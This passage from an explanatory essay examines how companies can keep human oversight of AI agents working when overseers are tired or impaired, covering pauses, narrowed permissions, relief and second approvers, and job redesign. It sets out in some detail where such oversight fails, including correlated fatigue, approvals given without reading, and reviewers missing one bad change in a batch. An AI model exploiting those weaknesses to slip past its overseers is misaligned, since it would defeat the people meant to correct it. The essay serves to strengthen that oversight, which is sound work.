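| Response | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent | Work that can safely stop | Stopping may itself cause harm |
| Narrow its permissions | Long jobs with a few dangerous steps | Urgent steps may go undone |
| Call a relief overseer | Decisions that can wait for a briefing | Someone rested must be within reach |
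| Require a second person | Irreversible actions | Both people may be tired |

Pausing is the obvious choice for an agent that is tidying old files. But it wouldn't help with the full disk, because the customers' orders are filling it, not the agent. In other jobs a pause is dangerous. An agent might be blocking an intruder on the company's network, regulating the cooling of a data center, or moving money that has left one account but not yet reached another.

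Under the lane-keeping rules, stopping also counts as a risk, because other cars can hit one standing still on a motorway. The car therefore normally keeps moving while it waits for the driver, then looks for the safest place to stop. The equivalent for an AI agent is a set of safe stopping points that the developer defines in advance. The transfer between accounts, for example, should either finish or undo itself before a pause takes effect. Work that can't stop at all, such as cooling, needs a simpler automatic controller to take over with fixed settings. The company should practice these pauses during the day, when rested staff can repair whatever goes wrong.

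Narrowing the agent's permissions is like slowing the car down. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying in advance what an agent may do without approval. A company could prepare one list for when a fit overseer is on duty and a shorter one for when there isn't one. If the engineer on duty failed a check, the agent would switch to the shorter list, which would still let it read data and make changes that are easy to undo, but not delete anything. The engineer could stay at work and approve minor requests, so being failed wrongly would have milder consequences for them and they would have less reason to cheat.

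This only works if the company knows which actions are easy to undo. Nobody can take back an email to a customer, even though sending one looks minor. Small changes can also add up to something that would take weeks to reverse, so the shorter list should limit the number of changes as well as their type.

### Relief overseers and second approvers

A relief overseer has to be rested, reachable and familiar with the system. Someone woken at home by a call will be groggy for the first few minutes. A company with offices in several time zones can instead send night-time requests to an office where it is daytime. Either way, the new overseer needs a briefing and should answer a few handover questions before approving anything.

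One relief overseer may not be enough. The imperfect test described earlier failed staff on 121 of 1,000 shifts. If failures were independent, at least two people in a team of eight would fail on about 25 percent of nights, and at least three on about 6 percent. The company can either pay for more relief staff or let the agent's work slow down on those nights.

Requiring two people to approve an action helps most when both are fit. Suppose again that a fit engineer misses 20 percent of harmful requests and an impaired one misses 50 percent. If each judges the request independently, the chance that everyone misses it is:

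| Who reviews the request | Chance that it gets through |
|---|---|
| One fit engineer | 20% |
| Two fit engineers | 4% |
| One fit and one impaired engineer | 10% |
| Two impaired engineers | 25% |

Two impaired engineers are therefore a weaker safeguard than one fit engineer. They are also unlikely to make their mistakes independently. If the second engineer sees that a colleague has approved a request and clicks "approve" without reading it, the chance that the request gets through rises from 25 percent towards 50 percent.

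Two engineers who work the same shift tend to be impaired at the same time. Suppose each is impaired on 10 percent of nights. If their impairments were independent, both would be impaired on 1 percent of nights. But they have been awake for a similar number of hours, are at the same point in the body clock, and may have spent the previous night dealing with the same emergency. If the second engineer is impaired on half of the nights when the first is, both will be impaired on 5 percent of nights. At Peach Bottom, where whole crews dozed, the correlation was probably even stronger.

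The second approver should come from another shift or time zone and should decide without seeing the first person's answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and the same method would work between colleagues. They also advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval. Two engineers with the same deadline both want the agent to finish, even if they are well rested. Only approvals should require two people, so that either person can stop the agent alone.

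### The case for fixing the job

Critics of human oversight can object that these checks screen the person when the problem is the job itself. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green makes a broad version of this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which surveys 41 policy documents on how people should supervise algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare. Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require human discretion, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support any of these approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

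In one of Green's examples, London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In another, American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended release, which raised detention rates. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify. Nothing suggests that these people were drunk or short of sleep, so most of them would have passed a fitness check.

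Green's second argument is that a rule requiring human oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and shifts blame for any harm it causes from the leaders who chose it to the frontline worker. Fitness checks could make this worse. A company whose agent deleted a customer's data could cite a certificate showing that the overseer had been alert and competent, and conclude that the overseer was at fault.

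Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

Human oversight appears to work better for some tasks. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that staff could override many of its errors. Checking whether a database holds the only copy of a record is also easier than checking a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. But Green's demand for evidence applies equally to AI agents, and a company could supply that evidence by testing its overseers with planted errors and replayed runs. It would have to be willing to withdraw the agent if rested, competent engineers still missed too many errors.

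Oversight work can also make people less fit. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* compared people who supervised a self-driving vehicle with people who drove manually, all on their usual sleep schedules. Those who supervised felt sleepier, fell asleep involuntarily more often, and had slower reactions and more lapses of attention. The word "unmasks" in the title suggests that the participants were already sleepy, and that supervising exposed sleepiness that manual driving kept hidden.

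In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioral scientist Michael Hallsworth warns that some overseers have too little to do and stop paying attention, while others have more output to verify than they can handle. He cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12 percent more mental fatigue, though a survey can't establish that the oversight caused the fatigue. The right remedy may depend on the problem, with a lighter workload for overloaded overseers and less dull work for bored ones.

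Whether a company would prevent more misses by redesigning the job or by screening its overseers depends on how often they are impaired. In the earlier example of 1,000 shifts, with impairment on 3 percent of them, a perfect fitness test with a fit replacement every time would prevent 9 misses. A better-designed job that raised a fit engineer's hit rate from 80 to 85 percent would prevent about 49, even if it did nothing for impaired engineers. But if engineers were impaired on 30 percent of shifts, the perfect test would prevent 90 misses and the better job 35. The two would prevent the same number at an impairment rate of about 14 percent.

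### Breaks, rotation and fewer requests

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and sharing long jobs among several overseers, but they do not measure how much any of these helps. In Mackworth's older clock-monitoring experiments, volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in detection. EU aviation rules normally let airport screeners review a steady flow of x-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes of other activity. An AI company cannot infer from either figure how long its engineers can review requests, but it could try several schedules and compare how many planted errors the engineers catch under each.

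Rotating overseers only helps if the next task is different enough, because an engineer who moves from one agent's log to another's is still monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers alternate between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which would also keep their skills in practice. But every change of overseer requires a new briefing. If a briefing takes 5 minutes, rotating every 20 minutes would take up a quarter of each turn.

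Sending overseers fewer requests addresses approval fatigue more directly. Such fatigue may explain why Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous command late in a session. Mitchell and colleagues propose automating checks that need no human judgment, and reviewing a completed block of work as a whole instead of step by step. But a reviewer can miss one bad change in a block of 30, and the agent may already have made it by then. Irreversible steps should therefore keep their own approval requests.

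Even a company that did all this well would need some check on its overseers, because many causes of impairment have nothing to do with the job, such as the flu, drinking at lunch, or three nights up with a newborn. Checks can also show whether the new design works. If engineers still fail more alertness tests at the end of a shift than at the start, the shifts are probably too long.

### What AI developers have published

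Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has published a fatigue program for the trained vehicle operators who supervise its AI. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) mentions such a program, and *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022) sets out how to prevent, monitor and mitigate operators' fatigue while they test cars on public roads.

Waymo's framework for keeping test drivers attentive has five parts, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022): continued education, awareness and reporting, real-time assessment of vigilance, supplemental engagement, and adaptive scheduling. These combine checks on the driver with changes to the job. Axios' *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) reports that Waymo urged the rest of the industry to adopt such programs, and that its safety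 researcher Francesca Favaro considers driver-monitoring cameras helpful but not sufficient. The framework is a proposal, so it is better evidence of what Waymo considers necessary than of what reduces crashes.

Waymo's test drivers sit in the car and may have to act within seconds. Its remote assistance staff are more like engineers who answer an agent's requests, because they can help a car that needs it but can't drive it remotely. Waymo says it documents requirements for this work and tests it, but the fatigue program it describes in the same document is for vehicle operators.

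Anthropic's automated filter for its coding agent instead reduces how often safety depends on the user's alertness. Companies that still rely on a person for the remaining decisions could publish what Waymo published for its drivers. They could also report how often overseers fail a check, how often a fit replacement arrives in time, and what the agent does when no one comes.
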